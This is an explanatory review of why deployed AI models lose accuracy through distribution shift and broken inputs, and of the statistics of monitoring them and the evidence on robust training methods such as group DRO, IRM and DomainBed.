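# Keeping deployed AI systems performing well: robust methods, automated monitoring and the evidence that they work

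## Why deployed AI systems get worse, and the two kinds of remedy

An AI model is a mathematical function that developers fit to past examples and then apply to new cases. Before release, they test it on examples held out of the fitting and use the score to predict how well it will work in use. The prediction holds as long as new cases resemble the old ones and reach the model in the same form. Often the cases or their form change, and measured performance falls even though nobody has changed the model. *Degradation* means any fall in measured performance after release, whatever its cause.

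Developers have two remedies. They can build a model whose performance drops little when conditions change, or they can monitor the system in use and step in when its performance drops. Other AI models increasingly do part of this monitoring. The subject here is the quality of ordinary work when no one is attacking the system.

### One prediction, from input to label

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation. One of them estimates the chance that a hospital patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. Its *input* includes vital signs, recent laboratory values, medication orders and nursing notes. The *model* uses these to compute a probability, the *output*. The ward team reviews a list of patients whose probability is above a set threshold, and whatever the team then does is the *action*. One to three days later, the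 hospital's records show whether the patient went to intensive care. This is the *label*, the correct answer used to score the prediction. A chatbot has the same chain of steps, but in many cases nobody records the correct answer.

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data that developers built or tested a model on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians treat cases as draws from a joint distribution p(x, y), where x is the input and y is the correct answer. They can factor this distribution as p(y|x) · p(x) or as p(x|y) · p(y), and the main types of shift differ in which factor changes.

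In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the relation between input and correct answer, does not. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers whose buying habits change with the seasons while fraudsters carry on as before. A model can still suffer because it learned the relation only where it had examples. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, illustrates this with a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons.

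*Label shift* is a change in how often each correct answer occurs, p(y), while the cases with a given answer look the same as before. Suppose that flu accounts for 10% of a clinic's coughing patients in October and 30% in January, and that a certain mix of fever and aches is four times as common among flu patients as among the others. The probability that a patient with that mix has flu rises from about 31% in October to about 63% in January, but a model fitted to October's patients will still give 31% in January.

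*Concept drift* means that the relation between input and correct answer changes. The textbook chapter gives fashion as an example. A shop's model that once correctly sorted coats into stylish and dated will, some years later, be wrong about the same coats. In the hospital, a larger intensive-care unit that admits milder cases would cause concept drift, because patients with the same vital signs would be transferred more often. Label shift also changes p(y|x), as the flu figures show and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes in its classification, but concept drift is a change in p(y|x) that the new label frequencies don't fully explain. Many authors call label shift "prior probability shift" and concept drift "concept shift". Real changes also tend to combine several kinds of shift.

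Two further causes have more to do with the engineering around the model than with changes in the world. The first is *broken or late inputs*. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) describes a mobile app whose recommendations depended on columns of user data. When the columns filled up with missing values, users could no longer engage normally with the recommendations, and the company noticed only when accuracy dropped. An engineer interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) recalled an input that had lacked half its values for a "long time". In the hospital, the late input is typically a blood result still pending when the model runs. The two engineering accounts are old for this field, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), in which Naveed, Barnett and colleagues review 136 papers, still lists missing values, corrupted data and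 bugs in the data pipeline among the causes of failure.

The second is a *change to the surrounding software* while the model stays the same. For example, if an update to a fitness app switches body weight from kilograms to pounds, the app's calorie model will treat an 80-kilogram user as weighing 176 kilograms. Similar changes are harder to notice in hospitals, where a new form or a different order of work can alter when a nurse enters a value and what a blank field means. Statistically, both kinds of fault look like distribution shift, but the remedy is different because an engineer can fix a broken column or a wrong unit and can't prevent a seasonal change.

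Acting on a model's predictions can also cause trouble. *Environment and Distribution Shift* imagines a lender whose model has found that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants find out and buy Oxfords, so shoes no longer predict repayment. In a hospital, acting on a prediction may also change the label. If the ward team treats a patient on the list so well that no transfer follows, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records.

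### Measuring the fall

*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that turn out correct. It is simple to understand but easy to misread when one answer is rare. In Kopanitsa's hospital example, about 9% of cases ended in a transfer to intensive care, so a system that always predicted "no transfer" would be about 91% accurate but miss every transfer.

For models that give a score or a probability, researchers therefore assess how well the model ranks cases. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*). It equals the chance that the model scores a random positive case (a patient who did go to intensive care) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point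 out that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would not change its AUROC, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for major surgery.

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the event. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe an older British comparison that shows how much it can matter. Two models of heart-disease risk ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the customary threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for intervention. The other model had the slightly higher AUROC but overestimated risk and selected 206.

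Two numbers summarise calibration. The *intercept* concerns whether predictions are too high or too low overall, with a target of 0, and the *slope* concerns their spread, with a target of 1. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme: too high for people at high risk, too low for people at low risk. Both numbers live on the scale of log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). In the form that *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* uses, the relation is

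log-odds of the observed frequency = intercept + slope × log-odds of the prediction.

With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.7, a predicted 80% corresponds to an observed frequency of about 73%. The predicted odds are 4 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 1.386. Multiplying that by 0.7 gives 0.970, which is equivalent to odds of 2.64 to 1, or about 73%. A predicted 5% means odds of 1 to 19, with a natural logarithm of −2.944. Multiplying that by 0.7 gives −2.061, which is equivalent to an observed frequency of about 11%. If the ward's list starts at 10%, a patient with a predicted 5% is wrongly left off it.

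This kind of degradation does not change the AUROC, which depends only on how patients are ranked. Multiplying all the log-odds by 0.7 pulls them towards zero but leaves them in the same order. Someone who monitors only the AUROC will therefore miss the problem. It is comparatively easy to fix. With enough recent labels, an analyst can estimate the intercept and slope and use them to correct each prediction, a procedure called *recalibration*. Because recalibration also leaves the order unchanged, it cannot improve a ranking that has become less accurate. For that, the developers must restore the inputs or refit the model.

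Many researchers, including Van Calster and colleagues in their 2024 guidance, estimate the intercept separately, with the slope fixed at 1. Published intercepts estimated this way cannot be used with the estimated slope in the formula above.

### Robustness and monitoring

*Robustness* is how little performance falls under a stated distribution shift. The shift must be stated because a model may perform well through seasonal changes in shopping but badly when a column is missing. One classic method for handling covariate shift uses unlabelled inputs from the new setting. Developers train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then retrain the main model with extra weight on the old examples that most resemble the new. The method fails for kinds of input that never occurred in the old data, because there are no examples of them to reweight.

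Robust methods work from the first changed case, before anyone has detected the change or labelled new data. However, each method relies on an assumption about what will change and what will stay the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight while the pictures stay the same. No training on the earlier data could have prepared a model for that. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* concludes that a model facing concept drift needs further training, possibly with newly labelled examples. The owner of a robust model also still has to check whether it is performing well.

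*Monitoring* is meant to supply that indication. Naveed and colleagues define it as continuously observing a system in production, by collecting and analyzing relevant data, to keep its operations stable and its predictions good. Monitoring can reveal problems that no developer foresaw, such as a wrong unit of measurement or an epidemic, but it does not fix them. Someone must still find the cause and choose a response, and users get worse predictions until then.

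A monitor can also raise alarms about harmless changes. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), an account of work at Meta, describes models with tens of thousands of input features, some of which are almost always corrupt. When an unimportant feature breaks, accuracy usually doesn't change. An alarm about inputs is therefore a reason to check performance, but only weak evidence that it has fallen. The two remedies partly compensate for each other's limits. Robust methods reduce the damage while people find out what went wrong, and monitoring catches shifts that those methods did not allow for.

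Monitoring can be manual, with engineers inspecting the system from time to time, or partly or wholly automatic. Much automatic monitoring is simple arithmetic, such as a rule that sends a message when more than 5% of blood results are missing. *AI-enhanced monitoring* uses a trained model to monitor the system. This model may be a small classifier that estimates whether today's inputs differ from last year's, or a large language model prompted to grade another system's answers, known as an *LLM judge*. It can assess things for which nobody knows how to write a rule, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source. But it also makes its own errors, and it can degrade for the same reasons as the system it monitors.

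### Late answers, early signals and ways to release a change

The most direct way to monitor performance is to compare predictions with labels. *Label lag*, the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label, limits how soon anyone can do this. Among the four systems that Kopanitsa studied, the typical lag ranged from 24–72 hours for intensive-care predictions to two to eight weeks for a system that supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics. In other settings labels cost too much or never arrive, a problem that *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) also reports. These limits have led to interest in *telemetry*, which is operating data available at the moment of prediction, such as the share of missing inputs, delays and the number of requests. Telemetry measures the conditions under which a model works, so the correctness of the model's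 output still has to be inferred.

Software teams can also limit the damage from their own changes. In a *canary release*, they send a small share of traffic to the new version first and extend it to everyone only if nothing goes wrong. If the trial ends before labels arrive, they have to judge the new version by telemetry and other indirect signs. An *A/B test* randomly assigns users or requests to the old or new version and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, teams can attribute a difference larger than chance would produce to the version.

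*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* describes how on-call engineers at Meta investigate whether a model in production is broken and should be rolled back. Rollback helps when an update is faulty or a model was retrained on corrupt data. It does little when the world has changed, because the earlier version is, if anything, less suited to the new conditions.

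### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have taken very different approaches to studying whether these remedies work. Theory can establish what no method could achieve, and what a method will achieve if its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in practice. In controlled experiments, researchers produce the shift themselves, so they know exactly when it began and can attribute the fall in performance to it, but an artificial shift may be simpler than anything a hospital or a shop would encounter. Validation studies compare an AI monitor's verdicts with human judgement or known answers to measure its error rates, at least for the cases in the study.

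Long-term observational studies, which follow deployed systems for months or years, can show that performance fell and what else changed at the time, but they seldom isolate the cause because many things change at once. Intervention studies test whether performance recovers after somebody acts, and they are most convincing when they include a comparison group that went without the repair. Outsiders can put the same questions to commercial language-model services every month, which reveals changes but doesn't explain them. Incident reports give the provider's own explanation, often in fine detail, but only for failures that the company noticed and chose to publish. Surveys record what organisations say they do about declining performance, which may differ from what they actually do.

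## Theory: what can be known without the correct answers

A system's inputs and outputs are available immediately, but the correct labels arrive late or never. A short proof shows that, without further assumptions, no amount of this unlabelled data is enough to determine the system's accuracy in deployment.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose that a classifier answers yes or no on 1,000 new cases. In world A, every answer is correct. In world B, the old labelled data, the new inputs and the classifier's answers are the same, but the correct label for every new case is reversed, so every answer is wrong. Any procedure that estimates accuracy from the old data and the new inputs must return the same number in both worlds, because its data is the same. If it returns 90%, it is 10 points off in A and 90 points off in B. The two errors always add up to 100 points, so the estimate is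 wrong by at least 50 points in at least one world. Adding more unlabelled cases does not help, because their correct labels could be reversed too. An AI monitor can do better only if it uses knowledge of the correct answers from its own training, and its estimate then depends on that knowledge being right.

The argument doesn't need a total reversal of the labels, which may seem far-fetched. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) constructed two worlds that are both consistent with the old data. The possible inputs are like finely spaced marks on a ruler. The old cases are on odd marks and have the label 0. The new cases are on even marks, which have the label 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The marks are so close together that a classifier that cuts the ruler at one point can barely distinguish the old cases from the new. Within each world,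 no mark changes its label, so even the covariate shift assumption holds. They proved that, for any training method and any amount of data, there is a choice of labels for which the resulting classifier has at least an even chance of being wrong on half or more of the new cases. Real labels rarely alternate like this, but that is outside knowledge, and the theorem shows that some such knowledge is necessary.

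Their theorem concerns training a classifier for new data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the counterpart for estimating the accuracy of an existing classifier. Suppose an analyst knows p(x, y) and q(x) perfectly, where p is the old distribution and q is the new one. The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data is then determined if and only if this knowledge, together with the analyst's assumptions about the shift, leaves just one possible q(y|x). No single estimator can therefore work for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues apply this limit to their own method, which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the old accuracy, then uses the share of new cases above it as the estimate of the new accuracy. The unlabelled data cannot confirm that this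 share still equals the accuracy after the shift.

A weaker aim is an upper limit on the new error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived one which, apart from a term for sampling error, reads

new error ≤ old error + ½ × divergence + λ.

The divergence measures how much the old and new inputs differ in ways that classifiers of the chosen type can detect, and an analyst can estimate it without labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single classifier of that type could achieve. If the old error is 8% and half the divergence is 5 points, the new error is at most 13% plus λ. But λ depends on the new labels. In the harmful version of the ruler example, it is close to 100%, which makes the limit useless. Similar inputs are therefore reassuring only if there are other grounds for believing that one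 classifier could do well in both settings.

Forcing the inputs to look similar is also risky. Some training methods learn features whose distribution is the same in the old and new data, which brings the divergence close to zero. Suppose 10% of old cases and 30% of new cases are positive. A classifier that uses only such features flags the same share of cases in both settings, so its error rates on the old and new data must add up to at least 20 percentage points. Matching the features therefore moves the mismatch from the divergence, which the analyst can measure, to the term that nobody can measure without labels.

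### Covariate shift: reweighting the old cases

Covariate shift is an assumption that settles q(y|x) directly, by setting it equal to p(y|x). Let ℓ(x, y) be 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then

new error = Σ q(x) p(y|x) ℓ(x, y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x, y).

The second expression is an average over old cases, whose labels are available, with each case weighted by w(x) = q(x)/p(x), a method called *importance weighting*. The same weights can be used for retraining, an idea that *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) credits to Shimodaira (2000).

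Suppose a clinic's flu classifier uses only the colour of a rapid test strip and flags every patient whose strip changes colour. Of 1,000 labelled patients in October, 100 had flu. The classifier flagged 80 of them and 90 of the 900 patients without flu, so it flagged 17% of all patients and had an accuracy of 89%. In January it flags 31% of patients.

One possible reason is that the clinic is short of staff and now sends away some patients whose strips stayed clear. In that case, patients with a coloured strip are as likely to have flu as they were in October, when 80 of 170 had it, but they make up more of the total. The weights are 31/17, or 1.82, for flagged patients and 69/83, or 0.83, for the rest. The 80 correct flags now count as 146 and the 810 correct all-clears as 673, which gives an estimated accuracy of 82% for January without using any labels from that month.

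When inputs are richer, analysts can't count this ratio directly, so they usually estimate it with a classifier that tells old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a case probability c of being new, the case's weight is c/(1 − c). An old case with an 80% probability of being new therefore counts four times. Where old cases are rare and new ones common, the estimate depends mostly on a few old labels. The amount of data needed can be very large. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of those cases can be unlabelled.

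Reweighting can also do serious harm if the assumption is false, as Ben-David and colleagues show with two examples in their paper on impossibility. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each available classifier answers 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. In the old data, the label is 1 up to 0.7, then 0 up to 0.9, then 1 again. Ordinary training sets the cut-off at 0.7, which misclassifies the inputs above 0.9. If all the new inputs lie above 0.9, reweighting ignores everything below that point and moves the cut-off to 1. If the labels above 0.9 are still 1, the reweighted classifier makes no errors and the ordinary one gets every case wrong. If those labels have changed to 0, the results are reversed, but the developers would have the same data in both cases.

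### Label shift: solving for the new frequencies

An epidemic, which is a label shift, would also explain the clinic's January figures. Let π be the share of patients who now have flu. If the strip still changes colour for 80% of them and for 10% of the rest,

share flagged = 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.10 + 0.70π.

October's 17% gives π = 10%, and January's 31% gives π = 30%. Flu has become three times as common, although the flag rate has less than doubled.

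Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of possible answers. A classifier's output ŷ depends on the correct answer y only through the input. If cases with a given answer look the same as before, the classifier must therefore give each output as often for them as before, and

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y), summed over the answers y.

An analyst estimates the rates p(ŷ|y) from old labelled data and the frequencies q(ŷ) by counting live outputs. This gives one equation for each output and one unknown for each possible answer. The analyst can solve the system by inverting the *confusion matrix*, the table of how often each output goes with each correct answer. Epidemiologists began using a form of this estimator in the 1960s. The solution also gives weights for retraining. Here each old flu case gets a weight of 3 and every other old case a weight of 7/9, and the probability that a flagged patient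 has flu rises from 47% to 77%.

The method works even for a biased or badly calibrated classifier, provided that every answer that now occurs also occurred in the old data and that the classifier's outputs differ enough between answers. With flag rates of 80% and 10%, an error of 1 percentage point in the measured share of flags becomes an error of 1.4 points in the estimate for flu. With rates of 30% and 20%, it would become 10 points, and with equal rates the flags would provide no information about flu.

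The label-shift formula also works only if the two rates do not change. Suppose that flu is no more common than in October, but a harmless cold virus is going round that also makes the strip change colour. If the strip now changes colour for 25.6% of the patients without flu, the classifier flags 8% of all patients correctly and 23% wrongly, again 31% in total. This is concept drift, because a coloured strip is now weaker evidence of flu. The formula would still give an estimate of 30% of patients with flu, three times the true figure.

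| Situation | Patients with flu | Flagged patients with flu | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 10% | 47% | 89% |
| January, epidemic (label shift) | 30% | 77% | 87% |
| January, clear strips turned away (covariate shift) | 16% | 47% | 82% |
| January, cold virus (concept drift) | 10% | 26% | 75% |

The live data looks the same in all three versions of January. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with inputs from two overlapping bell curves. Any method that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift there gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa. Concept drift can also leave the inputs unchanged. If flu had fallen to 5% of patients while the cold virus coloured the strips of 13.7% of those without flu, the classifier would still have flagged 17% of patients.

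Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an explanation. Under label shift, the share of flags must lie between 10% and 80%, so a share of 5% would prove that something other than label shift had happened. But 31% is compatible with every explanation in the table, so the clinic needs a small number of labels to choose between them. If it ran a laboratory test on 50 randomly chosen flagged patients, it could expect to find about 39 with flu if the cause was the epidemic, 24 if the clinic had been turning people away, and 13 if the cause was the cold virus.

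### Alarms that stay valid over time

Once labels arrive, an analyst can test whether accuracy has fallen. Monitoring repeats this test, which makes a false alarm more likely. A daily test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on 5% of the days when nothing is wrong. Over 30 such days, if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

Repeatedly checking a growing dataset causes the same problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated an analyst who recomputes a standard confidence limit as new cases come in. The limit failed 10% of the time, as intended, when the analyst looked once, but under continuous checking the share of runs with a false alarm quickly passed 10%. Dividing the permitted error among all the checks keeps that share within 10%, but more real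 changes go undetected.

The *CUSUM chart* (short for cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, takes a different approach and accumulates evidence from case to case. Suppose that a model normally makes 10% errors and its owner wants to know if this rises to 20%. The chart keeps a running score S, which starts at 0. After each labelled case,

S ← max(0, S + s),

where s is the logarithm of how much more probable the outcome is at 20% errors than at 10%. An error adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69, and a correct answer subtracts 0.12, since ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.12. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. While all is well, S loses 0.037 per case on average and stays near 0. The floor at 0 prevents a long good spell from building up a credit that would delay a later alarm. After the error rate doubles, S gains 0.044 per case on average. With h = 6.91 the average wait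 for a false alarm is at least 1,000 cases, because e to the power 6.91 is about 1,000, and the chart picks up the change after roughly 160 cases.

These figures assume independent cases and an error rate of exactly 10% beforehand. A hospital knows its model's normal error rate only from a test sample, and the rate may wander. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for such conditions. It uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits, one after each new case, that are very likely to be correct all at the same time. The procedure runs as follows:

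1. From held-out old cases, compute an upper limit U on the old error.
2. Choose a tolerance, the increase in error that the owner is willing to accept.
3. After each new label, compute a lower limit L on the live error from the confidence sequence.
4. Raise the alarm as soon as L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

If each of the two limits has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how often anyone checks. The method requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but no assumption about the type of shift. In the paper's simulations, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error with 1,000 held-out cases. For a model with 10% errors and a tolerance of 5 points, L would therefore have to exceed 17.5% to raise an alarm.

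When conditions may change during monitoring, the test applies to the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record delays detection. Suppose the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 10,000 good cases. The average doesn't reach 17.5% until another 30,000 cases have come in. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a fresh test at every case and raising the alarm when any of them does. This weakens the guarantee considerably, because if each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, the average wait for a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 1/δ cases, or 20 cases when δ = 5%. To guarantee an average wait of 20,000 cases, δ must be 0.005%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another procedure of this family, whose expected delay varies inversely with the size of the rise in error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models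 for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method that keeps the test on the running average and its control of false alarms, and aims to shorten the delay.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a test based on betting to detect change. It gives each new case a strangeness score, such as the distance between prediction and label, and ranks it among the scores of old cases. The result is a *conformal p-value*, roughly the share of cases at least as strange as the new one. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on low values, so that each case multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p. Without a change, p averages 0.5 and the gambler has no advantage. After a change that makes strange cases common, the stake grows. Twelve cases in a row with p = 0.02 would multiply it by about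 110. The actual system divides the stake among several bets and moves it between them. The alarm goes off when the stake reaches a threshold c, and the chance that this ever happens without a change is at most 1/c, or 1% for c = 100.

A long quiet period can delay the alarm here too, because the stake may have shrunk before the change comes. The Shiryaev-Roberts variant adds up the gains that gamblers starting at each earlier moment would have made and raises the alarm when the sum reaches c. The average wait for a false alarm is then at least c cases.

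The basic form of such a test reacts to any change, even a welcome one. In one experiment by Prinster and colleagues, it raised an alarm when the new cases had become easier to predict. WATCH therefore applies importance weights to the old scores, so that it doesn't react to a covariate shift the weights can correct for. A second test monitors only the inputs. Prinster and colleagues diagnose concept drift if only the main test raises an alarm, and a covariate shift too extreme for the weights if both do. This rule could misdiagnose the effect of the clinic's cold virus, which changes both the share of coloured strips and what they mean. Both tests would eventually raise an alarm, so the diagnosis would be a covariate shift and would miss the change in meaning.

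On medical spending data, WATCH needed an average of 116 cases to detect concept drift, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test at the same 1% false-alarm level. But the slower test establishes that error has risen, or that it has risen by more than a tolerance if the owner sets one, while WATCH establishes only that the new cases no longer fit the assumed pattern. The first four versions of the WATCH paper also omitted a condition from a central theorem, that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. The fifth version gives a counterexample with three observations and adds the condition, which the practical form of WATCH already satisfied.

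### The price in labels

All these tests of accuracy need labels, and for small changes they need a lot of them. Suppose that an owner knows a model's normal accuracy to be 90% and wants to detect a fall to 88%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real fall. For a single test at a time fixed in advance, the number of labelled cases is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.88 × 0.12)) / 0.02]² ≈ 1,470.

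The two multipliers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 1,470 cases, the owner raises the alarm if measured accuracy is below about 88.7%. A model whose accuracy hasn't fallen would score that low by chance 5% of the time, and a model whose accuracy has fallen to 88% would do so 80% of the time.

The number of cases needed rises steeply as the fall gets smaller. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 70 cases, but detecting a fall to 89% takes about 5,700. To detect a fall to 88% when the 90% is an estimate from a test sample, the owner needs around 3,000 cases in that sample and another 3,000 from live use. CUSUM is also slower to detect smaller falls. A chart designed for the fall to 88% gains 0.0021 per case once the fall has happened, about a twentieth of the gain in the earlier example, so it takes about 20 times as long to reach the same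 threshold.

The calculation also assumes a random sample of cases, but the labels that arrive first are seldom a random sample. In a hospital, a transfer to intensive care may appear in the records within hours, but a patient can be labelled as not transferred only after the full period has passed. An analyst who uses only the labels available by the evening will therefore have too many transfers in the sample, and the measured accuracy can change by more than 2 points when the model's performance has not changed. The analyst can avoid this by drawing the sample when the predictions are made and waiting for all its labels before measuring accuracy.

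## Controlled experiments on methods that make models more robust

Robust methods are meant to limit the damage until labels arrive. To test one, researchers train a model on data from one set of conditions, score it on data from another, and compare it with a model from plain training. Plain training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Most of the large comparisons date from 2020 to 2023 and used image classifiers that are small by current standards. Their figures are out of date, but later work has retested some of their findings.

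### Higher accuracy and greater robustness

A claim that a method "improves robustness" can mean that the model is more accurate both before and after a distribution shift, or that it loses less accuracy when the shift occurs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with two models. Model A falls from 80% accuracy to 75%, and model B from 90% to 76%. B is more accurate both before and after the shift, but it loses 14 percentage points, while A loses 5.

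To tell the two apart, they compare each model with what is normal at its level of accuracy. They took 78 standard classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and plotted accuracy on the usual test set against accuracy on a shifted one. The models lay close to a curve, β, which is a straight line when both accuracies are in log-odds. *Effective robustness* is a model's height above this curve:

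effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − β(ordinary accuracy).

Suppose the shift halves a standard model's odds of a correct answer. At 80% ordinary accuracy, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so β is 66.7%. At 90%, they fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, so β is 81.8%. Model A's effective robustness is then 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points, and model B's is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points. B is still the better choice for an owner who expects only this shift, because its accuracy under the shift is 76%, compared with 75% for A.

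High effective robustness can also come with too large a loss of accuracy. Suppose developers made model A by applying a robust method to a standard model with an ordinary accuracy of 85%. The standard model would have scored 73.9% after the shift, so the method raised that score by 1.1 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by 5 points. Taori and colleagues call the gain after the shift *relative robustness*, and it can be negative. In their study, models trained against tiny, deliberately harmful changes to images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. Yet for ResNet-50, a common image network, such training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average.

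The researchers tested 204 models. For standard models, accuracy on the original ImageNet test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Most of the robust methods left models close to the accuracy this relationship predicted. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied datasets, but the gains were small and uneven. In the best case, accuracy fell by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, while one network trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted.

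### Training for the worst-off group

Plain training can produce a model that has a low average error but does badly on a small group. For example, a model might get 5% of examples wrong in one group and 40% in another. If the first group makes up 95% of the data, the overall error is 6.75%, but if the proportions are reversed after release, the overall error rises to 38.25%. A model with 12% errors in both groups would stay at 12% under any mixture.

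*Group DRO* (short for distributionally robust optimisation) aims for this second kind of model. It replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of the average loss in group g.

Developers mark each training example with its group. In each round of training, the algorithm computes each group's loss, increases the weight of the groups with high losses, and updates the model to reduce the weighted total. If only the proportions of the groups change, the model's overall error can't exceed its error on the worst group.

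Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that the simple version fails on large neural networks. Such networks can fit every training example, so the training loss is close to zero for all groups and the algorithm has no worst group to improve. The weak group's errors appear only on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited how closely the network could fit the training data, either with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. With this limit, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy remained high.

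### Learning what holds across environments

Group DRO needs examples from every group. A different family of methods is for environments that are missing from the training data altogether, such as a new hospital or a new camera. Developers train on several known environments and look for features whose relation to the answer is the same in all of them. In slides of tissue, for instance, the shade of the stain may go with tumours in one hospital and not in another, while the shape of the cells goes with tumours in both. The usual objective is

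average training loss + λ × disagreement between environments,

where λ sets how much the disagreement counts. A method called CORAL measures disagreement by comparing the means and covariances of the network's internal features in each environment. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) instead penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between environments.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that when λ is large, the penalty can raise the training error until the model performs worse in both old and new environments. It proposes reducing the disagreement only as far as possible without worsening the fit to the training data.

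Researchers used to struggle to tell whether these methods were better than plain training, because teams used different networks, data and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed, with nine algorithms and seven image datasets. Each dataset is divided into environments, which in PACS, for example, are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers trained on all but one environment, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each environment. They tried 20 random draws of settings for every algorithm and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

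Plain training averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets. CORAL, the best specialised method, averaged 67.2%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. Plain training also beat the best published averages on the four datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They attributed this mainly to a bigger network, data augmentation and careful tuning. They did not claim to have refuted the earlier papers, since the specialised methods might gain from the same improvements.

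The choice of settings, including λ, was a large part of the problem. One dataset contains handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the answer, and the link changes between environments. When the researchers chose settings by accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. When they used labelled examples from the hidden environment instead, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. IRM could therefore produce a better model, but developers would have needed labels from the hidden environment to identify it.

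### Shifts from real applications

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had doubts about some of their own datasets, pointing out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would just label some cartoons. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) presented a more realistic collection in *WILDS*, working with specialists to choose ten datasets in which the shift had arisen in practice. The table gives the results for six of them as percentages, where higher is better.

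| Task | New conditions | No shift | Plain training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals in automatic camera photos | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Toxic online comments | Worst-off demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
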